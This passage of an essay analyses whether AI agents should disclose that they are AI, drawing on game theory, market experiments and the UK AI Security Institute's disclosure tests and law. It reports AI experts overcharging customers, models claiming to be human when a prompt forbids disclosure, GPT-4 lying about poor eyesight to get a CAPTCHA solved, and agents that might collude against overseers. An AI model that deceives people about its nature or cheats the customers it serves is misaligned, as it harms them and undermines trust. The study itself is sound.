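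## Does disclosure help an agent make promises or deal with other AIs?

In the example with 50 humans and 50 agents, partners refused disclosed agents because they expected bad deals from them. A disclosed agent that could prove it would behave well would avoid this problem. A person who promises to keep a restaurant booking can't show the owner their intentions, but a deployer can show the owner an agent's instructions, its objective, or even its code. If the instructions are to cancel unwanted bookings a day ahead, and the owner can be sure that the agent runs on them, the agent's promise may be more credible than a human's. Only a disclosed agent can offer this evidence, so it raises A without changing H.

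### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out what happens when the evidence is perfect. Two people face a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but instead of choosing a move, each writes a program that will choose for them. A shared computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both people submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

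With the payoffs used earlier, both players cooperate and get 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing. In the ordinary game, a player gains by switching to defection because the other player's move stays the same, but here the switch changes that move too. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in papers from 1984 and 1988.

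Credible promises can still be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves however the others played. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. One program could therefore always cooperate while the other defects a third of the time, which gives their owners 2 and about 3.7. The first owner would still do worse by submitting a different program.

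Comparing texts is also fragile, since one extra space makes two programs different. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses logical proof instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which a program searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

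Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they search far enough for proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove S. Here, S is the statement "both programs cooperate". If S had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove S, and both programs find that proof and cooperate.

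Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so cooperation isn't guaranteed. But when Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population using eight programs, with more successful programs becoming more common, every starting population they sampled ended up cooperating.

### Why an AI agent is harder to read

These programs are a few lines long. A language model is made up of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what it will do in a particular negotiation, let alone prove it. Two deployers could check that they use the same model, but that wouldn't make their agents the same program, because each agent also follows its deployer's instructions.

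A partner could test the agent instead, but Duclaux and colleagues show when testing fails. If each player can replace their program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, and players don't pick their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. An agent that can tell a test from a real deal creates this problem, because it can behave well in every test and cheat afterwards.

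Swapping the model has the same effect. A deployer could show a restaurant one agent and run another, changing the behaviour without changing what the restaurant saw. An agent identifier gives the agent's claimed identity, but the restaurant would need proof that the message came from the model and instructions it inspected. An auditor might supply that proof, or hardware that signs a record of what it ran might.

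Incomplete evidence can still help. Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs with only partial information about their opponents. Cooperation generally rose with the amount of information, except in narrow ranges where the programs had little information. This is encouraging for agents that can't prove everything about themselves, though the simulated programs were far simpler than a language model.

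Deployers also have reasons to hide some of an agent's instructions. If the instructions let the agent pay up to $80 for something, a seller who reads them will ask for $80. The deployer would want to prove that the agent keeps its promises while hiding its price limit, but the seller would then have to trust that the hidden instructions contain nothing worse than a price limit.

### Experts who know more than their customers

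A customer is more likely to see a one-line description of an agent's objective than the agent's code. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested whether such a description is enough in markets for *credence goods*, which are services where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In car repair, for example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn that a small adjustment would have fixed the problem.

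Each market had four experts and four customers. Each customer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. The experts posted a price for each treatment, and customers either picked an expert or stayed away and kept 1.6.

Experts could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive treatment for a small one, or charging for the expensive treatment and giving the cheap one. Some markets had a *verifiability* rule, under which experts could charge only for the treatment they gave. Others had a *liability* rule, under which experts had to solve the problem. The AI experts ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

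The table gives efficiency, meaning total income as a share of the most the group could have earned. The AI experts facing human customers were told to maximize their own payoff. The figures for all-AI markets are calculated from the incomes Erlei reports and were the same for every objective he gave the AI experts.

| Experts | Customers | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
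| Human | Human | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| AI | Human | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| AI | AI | 27% | 27% | 100% |

Without rules, 66% of customers approached a human expert but only 44% approached an AI, even though the AI's prices were low. Customers were right to be wary, because the AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, whereas only 15–20% of human experts overcharged. Liability removed the difference in approach rates, because customers no longer had to trust the expert.

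One variation shows that customers can badly misjudge an AI when they read it as they would a person. Erlei gave an AI the records of 300 customers' choices in human markets. Under the verifiability rule, it charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. Those prices give an expert the same profit of 2 on either treatment, so there is no financial reason to cheat. Customers approached this AI as often as they approached humans, but it gave everyone the cheap treatment. They paid 4 for a half chance of gaining 10, for an average net gain of 1, which is less than they would have earned by staying away.

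### What happened when customers saw the objective

In a fourth kind of market, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. Customers always saw which experts had done so. In some groups the AI's objective was fixed as maximizing the expert's own payoff. In others the expert could choose a different one, such as maximizing the total payoff of both sides, or fairness between them. Erlei then showed the objective to some customers and not to others. These are the results without rules:

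| AI's objective | Shown to customers? | Customers who approached an expert | Efficiency | Average income per customer | Average income per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert's own payoff | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Expert's own payoff | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Every customer knew who was using an AI, so the label can't explain the gains in the first row. Letting experts choose a kinder objective improved efficiency only when customers could see the objective.

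The prices explain why. The selfish AI set prices of 3 and 5, while the AI that maximized the total payoff set prices of 4 and 8. When customers saw only the prices, 53% chose a selfish AI and 20% chose one that maximized the total. But the selfish AI always charged 5 and solved only half of the problems, so its customers broke even on average. The other AI was mostly honest in its treatment and charges, so its customers would gain about 4 on average. Once customers could see the objectives, 11% chose a selfish AI and 58% chose one that maximized the total.

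Disclosing an AI's objective helped much more than disclosing that it is an AI, at least where no law protected the customer. Under liability, disclosing the objective made no significant difference. Erlei's experiment had no group in which an AI passed as human, so it can't measure how much the AI label hurt these experts. The gap between 66% and 44% in the earlier markets suggests that it did hurt them.

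Experts who deployed an AI earned the most, 1.9 each, when it was selfish and customers didn't know it. Without rules, they would therefore prefer as a group to keep objectives hidden. Unravelling could still lead them to disclose voluntarily, starting with the experts whose AI looks after customers. Under the verifiability rule, experts instead earned the most by choosing the objective and disclosing it.

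These results depend on the disclosure being true, which the experimenter guaranteed. Erlei warns that without regulation customers will probably treat it as cheap talk, because a selfish expert would also claim a generous objective. The experts also didn't know that customers might see which objective they chose, so they had no reason to choose one just to impress customers.

An AI can disclose its true objective and still mislead customers. In Erlei's all-AI simulations, an AI told to care only about fairness gave the cheap treatment for about half of the big problems under the verifiability rule. An AI told to maximize the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time under liability. This was consistent with its objective, because overcharging only moves money from one side to the other, but a customer who read "maximize our total payoff" might well have expected an honest bill.

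### When the customer is also an AI

Erlei's results give little reason for optimism about disclosure in all-AI markets, even though AI customers need not share people's prejudice against AI. All the agents in those markets knew that the others were AIs, yet without liability no customer approached an expert in any simulation. Some experts' objectives would have led them to treat customers honestly, but the customers couldn't see those objectives and expected dishonesty.

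Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. In one-off markets without rules, customers again avoided experts, except those set to maximize the total payoff. Those experts' very low prices, which didn't cover the cost of honest treatment, apparently attracted the customers. GPT-5.1 experts with no stated objective always intended to cheat.

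When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all customers entered the market, but the experts kept cheating. With selfish experts, letting customers recognize individual experts reduced the four customers' combined income from 160 to 55, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. It raised their income from 103 to 184 when the experts had no stated objective. Customers looked mainly at prices and didn't reliably punish experts who had cheated them, so knowing which AI they were dealing with gave them little protection. Neither study tested AI customers that could see an expert's objective.

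### The secret handshake

An AI might still treat the words "I am an AI" as a sign that its partner will cooperate. Arthur Robson's 1990 model of the *secret handshake* shows how such a sign could spread and why it might fail. The model starts with a population that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so everyone gets a payoff of 1. A few newcomers send a signal that nobody has used before, cooperate with anyone who sends it back, and defect against everyone else. They get 1 from the old population, as the defectors do, but 3 from each other, so they spread.

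Then someone sends the signal but defects. This imitator gets 5 from every newcomer it meets, more than the newcomers get from one another, so imitators spread at their expense. Soon the signal no longer distinguishes cooperators from defectors, and the population returns to defection.

The handshake can last if agents gain nothing by cheating a cooperator. Dvorak and colleagues' stag hunt meets this condition, and imitators in it do worse than sincere senders as long as more than half of those who send the signal are sincere. A shared signal can therefore help agents coordinate on a plan that benefits them all, but it can't protect an agent whose partner gains by cheating.

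Saying "I am an AI" is a poor way for cooperative AIs to recognize each other, because humans can say it too, as they did on Moltbook, and so can selfish AIs. An agent identifier would keep out many of the humans but not the selfish AIs, which also qualify for one. Tennenholtz's program solves this problem because the signal is the whole program, so anyone who copies the signal also copies the part that makes the program cooperate.

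### Models told that they were playing themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether a language model cooperates more when it thinks its partner is the same model. Two players played a public goods game of 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points per round, and every point that either of them contributed gave both players 0.8 points.

The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. In the first two versions, the claim that they were playing themselves was false, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers also told models to prioritize either collective welfare or their own payoff. The table shows how many more points a model contributed per round, on average, when it was told it was playing itself.

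| Model | Both told to be collective, version 1 | Both told to be collective, version 2 | Both told to be selfish, version 1 | Both told to be selfish, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In version 1, collective models gave less to a supposed copy and selfish models gave more. Long and Teplica suspect the models reasoned from their own abilities, since some responses described both players as reasoning alike. A selfish model might then expect its copy to match its contributions, while a collective one might see a risk that its copy would defect.

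Version 2 reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer reminded the models every round whom they were playing. Long and Teplica conclude that the effect survived in a weaker form, but this seems to overstate what remained, since most of the effect disappeared and it reversed for two of the selfish models. The reminders may have caused part of the original effect, because Sonnet 4 sometimes mentioned them, and in one game it counted seven reminders and interpreted them as a hint to compete.

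In a third version, four real copies of the same model played together. Sonnet 4 with collective instructions now gave up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing with copies of itself, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference under any instructions. An agent therefore can't count on better treatment for disclosing which model it is, even from the same model.

These results also don't show whether AIs favour AIs over humans, because the partner was always presented as an AI. Long and Teplica suggest, as a next step, telling models that they are playing against humans. Erlei's selfish experts come closest to that comparison, and they cheated human and AI customers alike, even after he told them that real people would bear the losses. But they were instructed to maximize their own payoff, which left little room for favouritism.

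### Favouring AI without being told

An AI may favour other AIs without knowing who they are. In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films. A human had described one option in each pair and a language model had described the other. The models consistently tended to pick the option described by a language model.

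The evidence that models recognize their own kind is mixed. Long and Teplica cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at recognizing their own writing also preferred it more. They also cite work by Davidson and colleagues, which found no consistent self-recognition and concluded that models chose the answer they thought best. Models that share a taste in prose could show much the same bias without recognizing each other.

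AI buyers' preference for machine-written text could reverse the disclosure penalty for an agent that sells to them. The agent gains by writing as language models normally do, without having to say what it is. Adding typos and slang to pass as human may lose it the sale. If an AI buyer picks the machine-written description 60% of the time when two offers are equally good, a human seller who writes their own gets 40% of those sales, a third fewer than the competitor. The human could have a language model write the description, but would then depend on an AI to make sales. Whoever deploys the buying agent could reduce this bias by converting every offer to the same plain format before the agent compares them.

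That wouldn't help humans if agents came to prefer partners whose code or instructions they can check. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with its own copy, so it would defect against any human, however trustworthy. An agent that needs proof before it cooperates would likewise turn down honest people because they can't provide it, even if the agent had no bias against humans. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that agents able to inspect one another could collude against the people who are supposed to oversee them.

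## What makes agents disclose in practice?

The models so far assume that a decision to hide or disclose takes effect immediately. In practice, a deployer writes instructions, but a language model answers the customer who asks "Are you a human?" The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often language models answer truthfully and how easily a deployer can stop them from doing so.

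### What models say when asked

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) tested six text models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on 20 questions of this kind. Before each question, the model received one of 35 system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model. Five prompts described a helpful assistant, and the other 30 assigned a persona, such as a 20-year-old man called Tom. Ten of the persona prompts added no other instructions, ten also told the model never to break character, and ten also told it never to say it was an AI. Each model answered every combination of prompt and question ten times, for a total of 7,000 answers per model.

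With assistant prompts, most models almost always disclosed that they were AI, though EVI, from the voice company Hume, disclosed it much less often. With a simple persona, most models did so less than 50% of the time. When the prompt forbade disclosure, all six did so less than 1.5% of the time.

The persona result matters most for ordinary businesses, which may suppress disclosure without meaning to when they give a customer service agent a name and an age. But telling a model that it is a 20-year-old man comes close to telling it to be human, so the models may only have done what the prompt implied.

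AISI's newer test, *RealityTest* (2026), takes its questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who wrote or spoke what they would say to find out whether their partner was an AI. They asked directly in only 31% of their 3,152 messages. In others, they asked whether the partner was married, suggested a video call, or told it to ignore its instructions and provide a pancake recipe. They included no explicit test in 37% of messages.

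The direct questions went to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles, such as a bank's customer service worker or an AI companion. The prompts didn't mention disclosure. Text models' disclosure rates ranged from 8% (Mistral Large) to 92% (Claude Haiku 4.5), with GPT-5.1 at 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 31% and GPT-4o at 13%. Across the whole evaluation, models claimed outright to be human in 35% of answers. The oldest model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed less often than that company's newer ones, which is mildly encouraging, but all three companies have released more models since.

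The wording of the question explained more of the variation in the text models' answers (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Even Haiku 4.5 disclosed only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions.

Models disclosed much less in roles where the deployer was deceiving someone, such as a dating or investment scam, than in customer service. People also asked less often whether they were talking to an AI in those situations, perhaps because the question would offend a real date. A right to an honest answer therefore protects people less in scams than in customer service, even though they have more to lose.

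AISI then varied the instructions given to the three best text models and the three best speech models. The table shows those results next to the earlier ones.

| Instructions to the model | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, six of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| No persona or role | Almost 100% for most | 75–91% |
| Persona or role only | Below 50% for most | 52–78% |
| Never say you are an AI | Below 1.5% for all | 3–27% |

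Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI nearly 90% of the time when it was given no role, and less than 5% of the time when the prompt included a sentence forbidding disclosure.

### Roles that nobody meant as a disguise

A professional role can also stop a model from volunteering that it is an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open-weight models four questions about the source and limits of their expertise. Without a professional role, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of their answers. When told to act as a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, classical musician or small business owner, they did so in 36.2%. One model acting as a neurosurgeon described attending medical school, completing a six-year residency and performing thousands of operations.

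The drop shows that a model's behaviour without a role poorly predicts its behaviour in one. It doesn't mean that the models would have lied if asked whether they were AIs, because none of these questions asked that. Larger models did not reliably disclose more than smaller ones.

Diep then added a sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature. Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Across models, the effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of almost 90.

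Gausen and colleagues had less success with a similar sentence, "Always disclose you are AI when asked", which they tried on GPT-4o and EVI. When the rest of the prompt forbade disclosure, the disclosure rate stayed below 25% and was often zero. One likely reason for the difference is that the rest of Diep's prompt didn't address disclosure, while Gausen's sentence contradicted another instruction. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gausen's sentence also didn't increase GPT-4o's disclosure in text when the prompt contained only a persona.

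### How much does the deployer decide?

Together, these tests suggest that the choice of model strongly affects whether an agent discloses when the deployer doesn't mention disclosure, and matters much less when the deployer forbids it. A deployer who wants to disclose hardly needs to rely on the model, because a notice on the screen or a recorded sentence at the start of a call is enough.

However, the deployer doesn't fully control whether an agent discloses. If 1,000 customers ask an agent directly whether it is an AI, and it discloses 5% of the time despite instructions not to, about 50 of them learn that it is an AI and can tell others. That may be a serious risk for a company with a reputation to protect.

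Disclosure when asked gives customers only weak protection. If 31% of suspicious people ask directly and the model discloses 66% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did in a role, about one suspicious person in five gets a truthful answer. If the deployer's instructions cut the disclosure rate to 5%, about one in 65 does. These figures leave out people who discover the AI by other means, such as suggesting a video call, but also people who never become suspicious.

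### A learned incentive, or obedience to a task?

Agents have sometimes passed as human, or used a false identity, while doing a larger task. In 2023 OpenAI reported that during a safety test, GPT-4 had tried to get an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. In UK tests in 2026, agents used fake identities.

Cases like these have at least two explanations. The agent may simply be obeying instructions to do a task that telling the truth would hinder, without having been told that honesty comes first. Or it may have the learned incentive described at the start, a habit of concealment acquired because training rewarded finishing tasks.

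The explanations imply different behavior when an agent's instructions clearly require it to disclose. An obedient agent would tell the worker it was an AI even if that meant failing to get past the CAPTCHA. An agent with a learned habit of hiding would still hide at least some of the time, particularly when hiding helped it finish the task.

Existing tests suggest, but not decisively, that agents hide being AI out of obedience to their instructions rather than a learned incentive. Models with neutral prompts disclose almost every time, so they have no general habit of hiding, but they might still hide when it helps them, because nothing in those tests depended on the answer. When Diep gave models playing neurosurgeons permission to disclose, about a third of their answers still contained no disclosure, although the models had no task to finish and nothing to gain. They were probably imitating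 how surgeons talk, which is neither obedience to a task nor a learned incentive. A better experiment would keep the instructions the same and vary only how much the agent gains by passing as human.

The reason agents hide that they are AI matters for regulation. If they hide it because deployers tell them to, or set tasks that require it, regulators can hold deployers responsible for their instructions. If agents learned to hide it in training, an honest deployer could end up running an agent that does so, and only the developer could fix it.

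### What the law requires

An agent gains by hiding that it is an AI when (1 − d)(H − A) > dL. A law can change two of these terms. Fines raise L, the loss when a hidden agent is exposed, and inspections raise d, the chance of exposure.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) summarizes the rules. Providers, the firms that develop AI systems or market them under their own names, must design those systems to inform people when they are interacting directly with an AI. They must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers have separate duties, such as labelling deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

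The notice must come no later than the first interaction. That rules out waiting until the customer has decided to buy, as in one version of the online lender's trial.

The duty to inform people has two main exceptions. According to the law firm CMS, it doesn't apply when a reasonably well-informed person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Article also exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crimes, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

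The first exception suits chatbots like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, which almost everyone recognized without a label. But as people come to expect AI on every customer service line, a company might argue that its agent is obviously an AI even though it sounds exactly like a person. The Commission published guidelines on such questions in July 2026, but they aren't binding, and William Fry, another law firm, points out that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

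The main change in 2026 was to the timetable. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, note that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, kept the August date for the transparency rules. But systems already on the market before then have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. As Stanford HAI describes it, the law prohibits using a bot to intentionally mislead someone online in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. AISI's researchers overstate the law when they write that it requires AI systems to identify themselves. It probably doesn't cover an agent that hides that it is AI while making friends or booking a table by telephone. A separate California law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires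 a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

California's law requires intent to mislead, and a system prompt telling the model never to say it is an AI is good evidence of that intent. But a persona alone reduced disclosure to below 50% in most of the models that Gausen and colleagues tested, so a deployer could get much of the same effect without writing anything incriminating. The EU's rule is harder to evade this way because the provider must make sure that people are informed, regardless of intent.

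### How large does the penalty have to be?

Suppose a deployer earns 10 more by hiding an agent than by disclosing it, but loses L instead if the agent is caught. If an authority catches one hidden agent in ten, the expected gain from hiding is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the expected loss is 0.1 × L, so the penalty deters hiding only if L is greater than 90. If the authority catches one in a hundred, L has to be greater than 990. If it catches half, L only has to be greater than 10.

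Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to CMS. If a company earns an extra €1 million a year by hiding that its agents are AI, a €15 million fine deters it as long as the chance of getting caught that year is above one in 16. If hiding earns an extra €10 million, the chance has to be above 40%. Smaller fines would require more frequent detection to deter the company.

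A company is much more likely to be caught than its agent is to be exposed in any single conversation. A firm whose agent makes 100,000 calls a year uses the same instructions in all of them, so one recording or complaint can reveal the whole practice. An authority can also call the agent or ask to see its system prompt. For the online lender's chatbot, which only 3% of customers recognized, a few test calls by an inspector could have increased the risk of getting caught more than all its customers did.

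The law can also reduce the business a company loses by disclosing. A company may be reluctant to disclose if it thinks competitors will hide that their agents are AI and take its customers. If the law requires all of them to disclose, customers who dislike AI can still hang up, but they can't switch to a competitor that hides its use of AI.

Disclosure laws do little to deter people who are already committing serious crimes. The gangs behind romance-baiting scams risk prison for fraud and trafficking, so a fine for failing to disclose an AI adds little deterrence, even if a court could collect it. The laws mainly affect businesses that can be identified, located and fined.

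### Do labels make hidden agents more believable?

The main objection to disclosure laws is that they could help the agents that ignore them. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when they attached warnings to some false headlines, readers found the false headlines without warnings more believable, apparently because they took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. They called this the *implied truth effect*. If all honest agents disclose that they are AI, people may likewise assume that anyone who doesn't is human.

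In the example with 50 humans and 50 agents, a disclosure law could make hiding profitable for the agents that break it. When all 50 agents hide, an unlabelled partner is worth 9 on average, so people take their outside option of 10 and hidden agents earn nothing. If a law persuades 30 agents to disclose, the average value of an unlabelled partner rises to about 10.3. People then start accepting unlabelled partners again, and the 20 agents that still hide earn 4 each.

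But the same change also restores the deals of all 50 humans. People are right to trust unlabelled partners more, because a larger share of them are now human. The implied truth effect is harmful only if trust rises more than the facts justify.

That could easily happen if the agents that keep hiding are the worst ones. Suppose 45 agents obey the law and the other five are scammers, each of whom costs a partner 20. An unlabelled partner is then worth about 9.1 on average, less than the outside option, even though 50 of the 55 unlabelled partners are human. People who notice only that hidden agents have become rare would keep accepting partners they should refuse.

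Labels on honest agents may not raise trust in unlabelled partners much, because people may already trust those partners fully. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study treated an unknown partner like a human. The effect should be larger where people have become suspicious, as they may be on dating sites.

Labelling humans as well as AI agents can also help. In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues marked some true headlines as verified, and the implied truth effect disappeared, because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline was true. Personhood credentials would label humans in a similar way, with the drawbacks described earlier. None of the experiments on AI partners covered here labelled only some of the agents, so the size of the effect in this setting is unknown.

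### Deployers, developers or platforms?

A duty to disclose could fall on the deployer that runs the agent, the developer that trains the model, or the platform that carries the conversation.

**Deployers** usually get the profit from hiding that an agent is AI, so fining them offsets it directly. They also write the instructions and know whether customers are likely to expect a human. But there are many deployers, often in other countries, and regulators have no single place to check them all. Telephone calls have no screen for a label, and where there is a screen, deployers can comply in ways that few people notice. Gausen and colleagues found that the AI labels on Claude and Character.AI were in small type, and suggest this may have been deliberate, to satisfy transparency rules without disturbing users who want immersion.

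The EU places the duty to inform people on an agent's provider rather than its deployer. A company that builds its own agent is usually both, so the distinction matters little there. But if a company buys a finished agent and instructs it never to disclose, that company gains from the concealment while the rule mainly addresses the provider. A provider can protect itself by putting the notice where customers can't remove it, such as in a fixed opening sentence.

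**Model developers** are few, and a change to one model affects every deployer that uses it. Gausen and colleagues want models to disclose that they are AI whenever they are asked directly, whatever the system prompt says. They suggest rewarding honest answers about identity during training, training models to resist prompts that forbid disclosure, and adding filters that detect the question and correct the answer. Their rule would let a model keep playing a role, so it could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but not to "Are you a human?"

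They argue that this is the only form of disclosure that deployers can't remove on their own. That is more a goal than a description of today's models, since a single sentence stops them from disclosing. Better training would help, but four of the six models they tested have open weights, so a deployer could retrain them. A deployer could also use a second program to delete any admission before the customer sees it.

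The proposed rule also doesn't require disclosure in response to a question such as "What was your childhood like?", because people who enjoy role-play may ask it without wanting to break the illusion. But 18% of the messages in *RealityTest* asked about the partner's life or background to find out whether it was human. Someone who tests an agent this way and hears about a happy childhood will probably trust it more.

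**Platforms**, such as messaging services and booking sites, see conversations from many deployers and can run detection software on all of them. Doing so would raise d even for agents whose deployers ignore the law. But most senders are human, so many of those flagged could be human too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 senders are agents, and a detector correctly classifies 77% of agents and 77% of humans, matching GPTZero's overall accuracy on single conversations. It would flag about 39 agents and 219 humans, so 85% of those flagged would be human.

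The machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires could make detection more reliable, at least for models whose developers comply. They are less useful on the phone because, as Gausen and colleagues note, detecting synthetic speech in a live call is still unsolved. Platforms may also be reluctant to search thoroughly for hidden agents, which bring them traffic and fees.

For businesses, the best starting point seems to be a duty on deployers to disclose, backed by fines, because deployers are the ones who profit. Developers can then make disclosure harder to suppress, and platforms can help find the deployers that suppress it anyway. Detectors raise so many false alarms that a platform shouldn't block everyone they flag, but it could ask flagged senders to state whether they are human or AI. Answering would take humans only a few seconds. If an agent answered "human", its deployer would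 have made a false statement on record, which an authority could use as evidence of intent.
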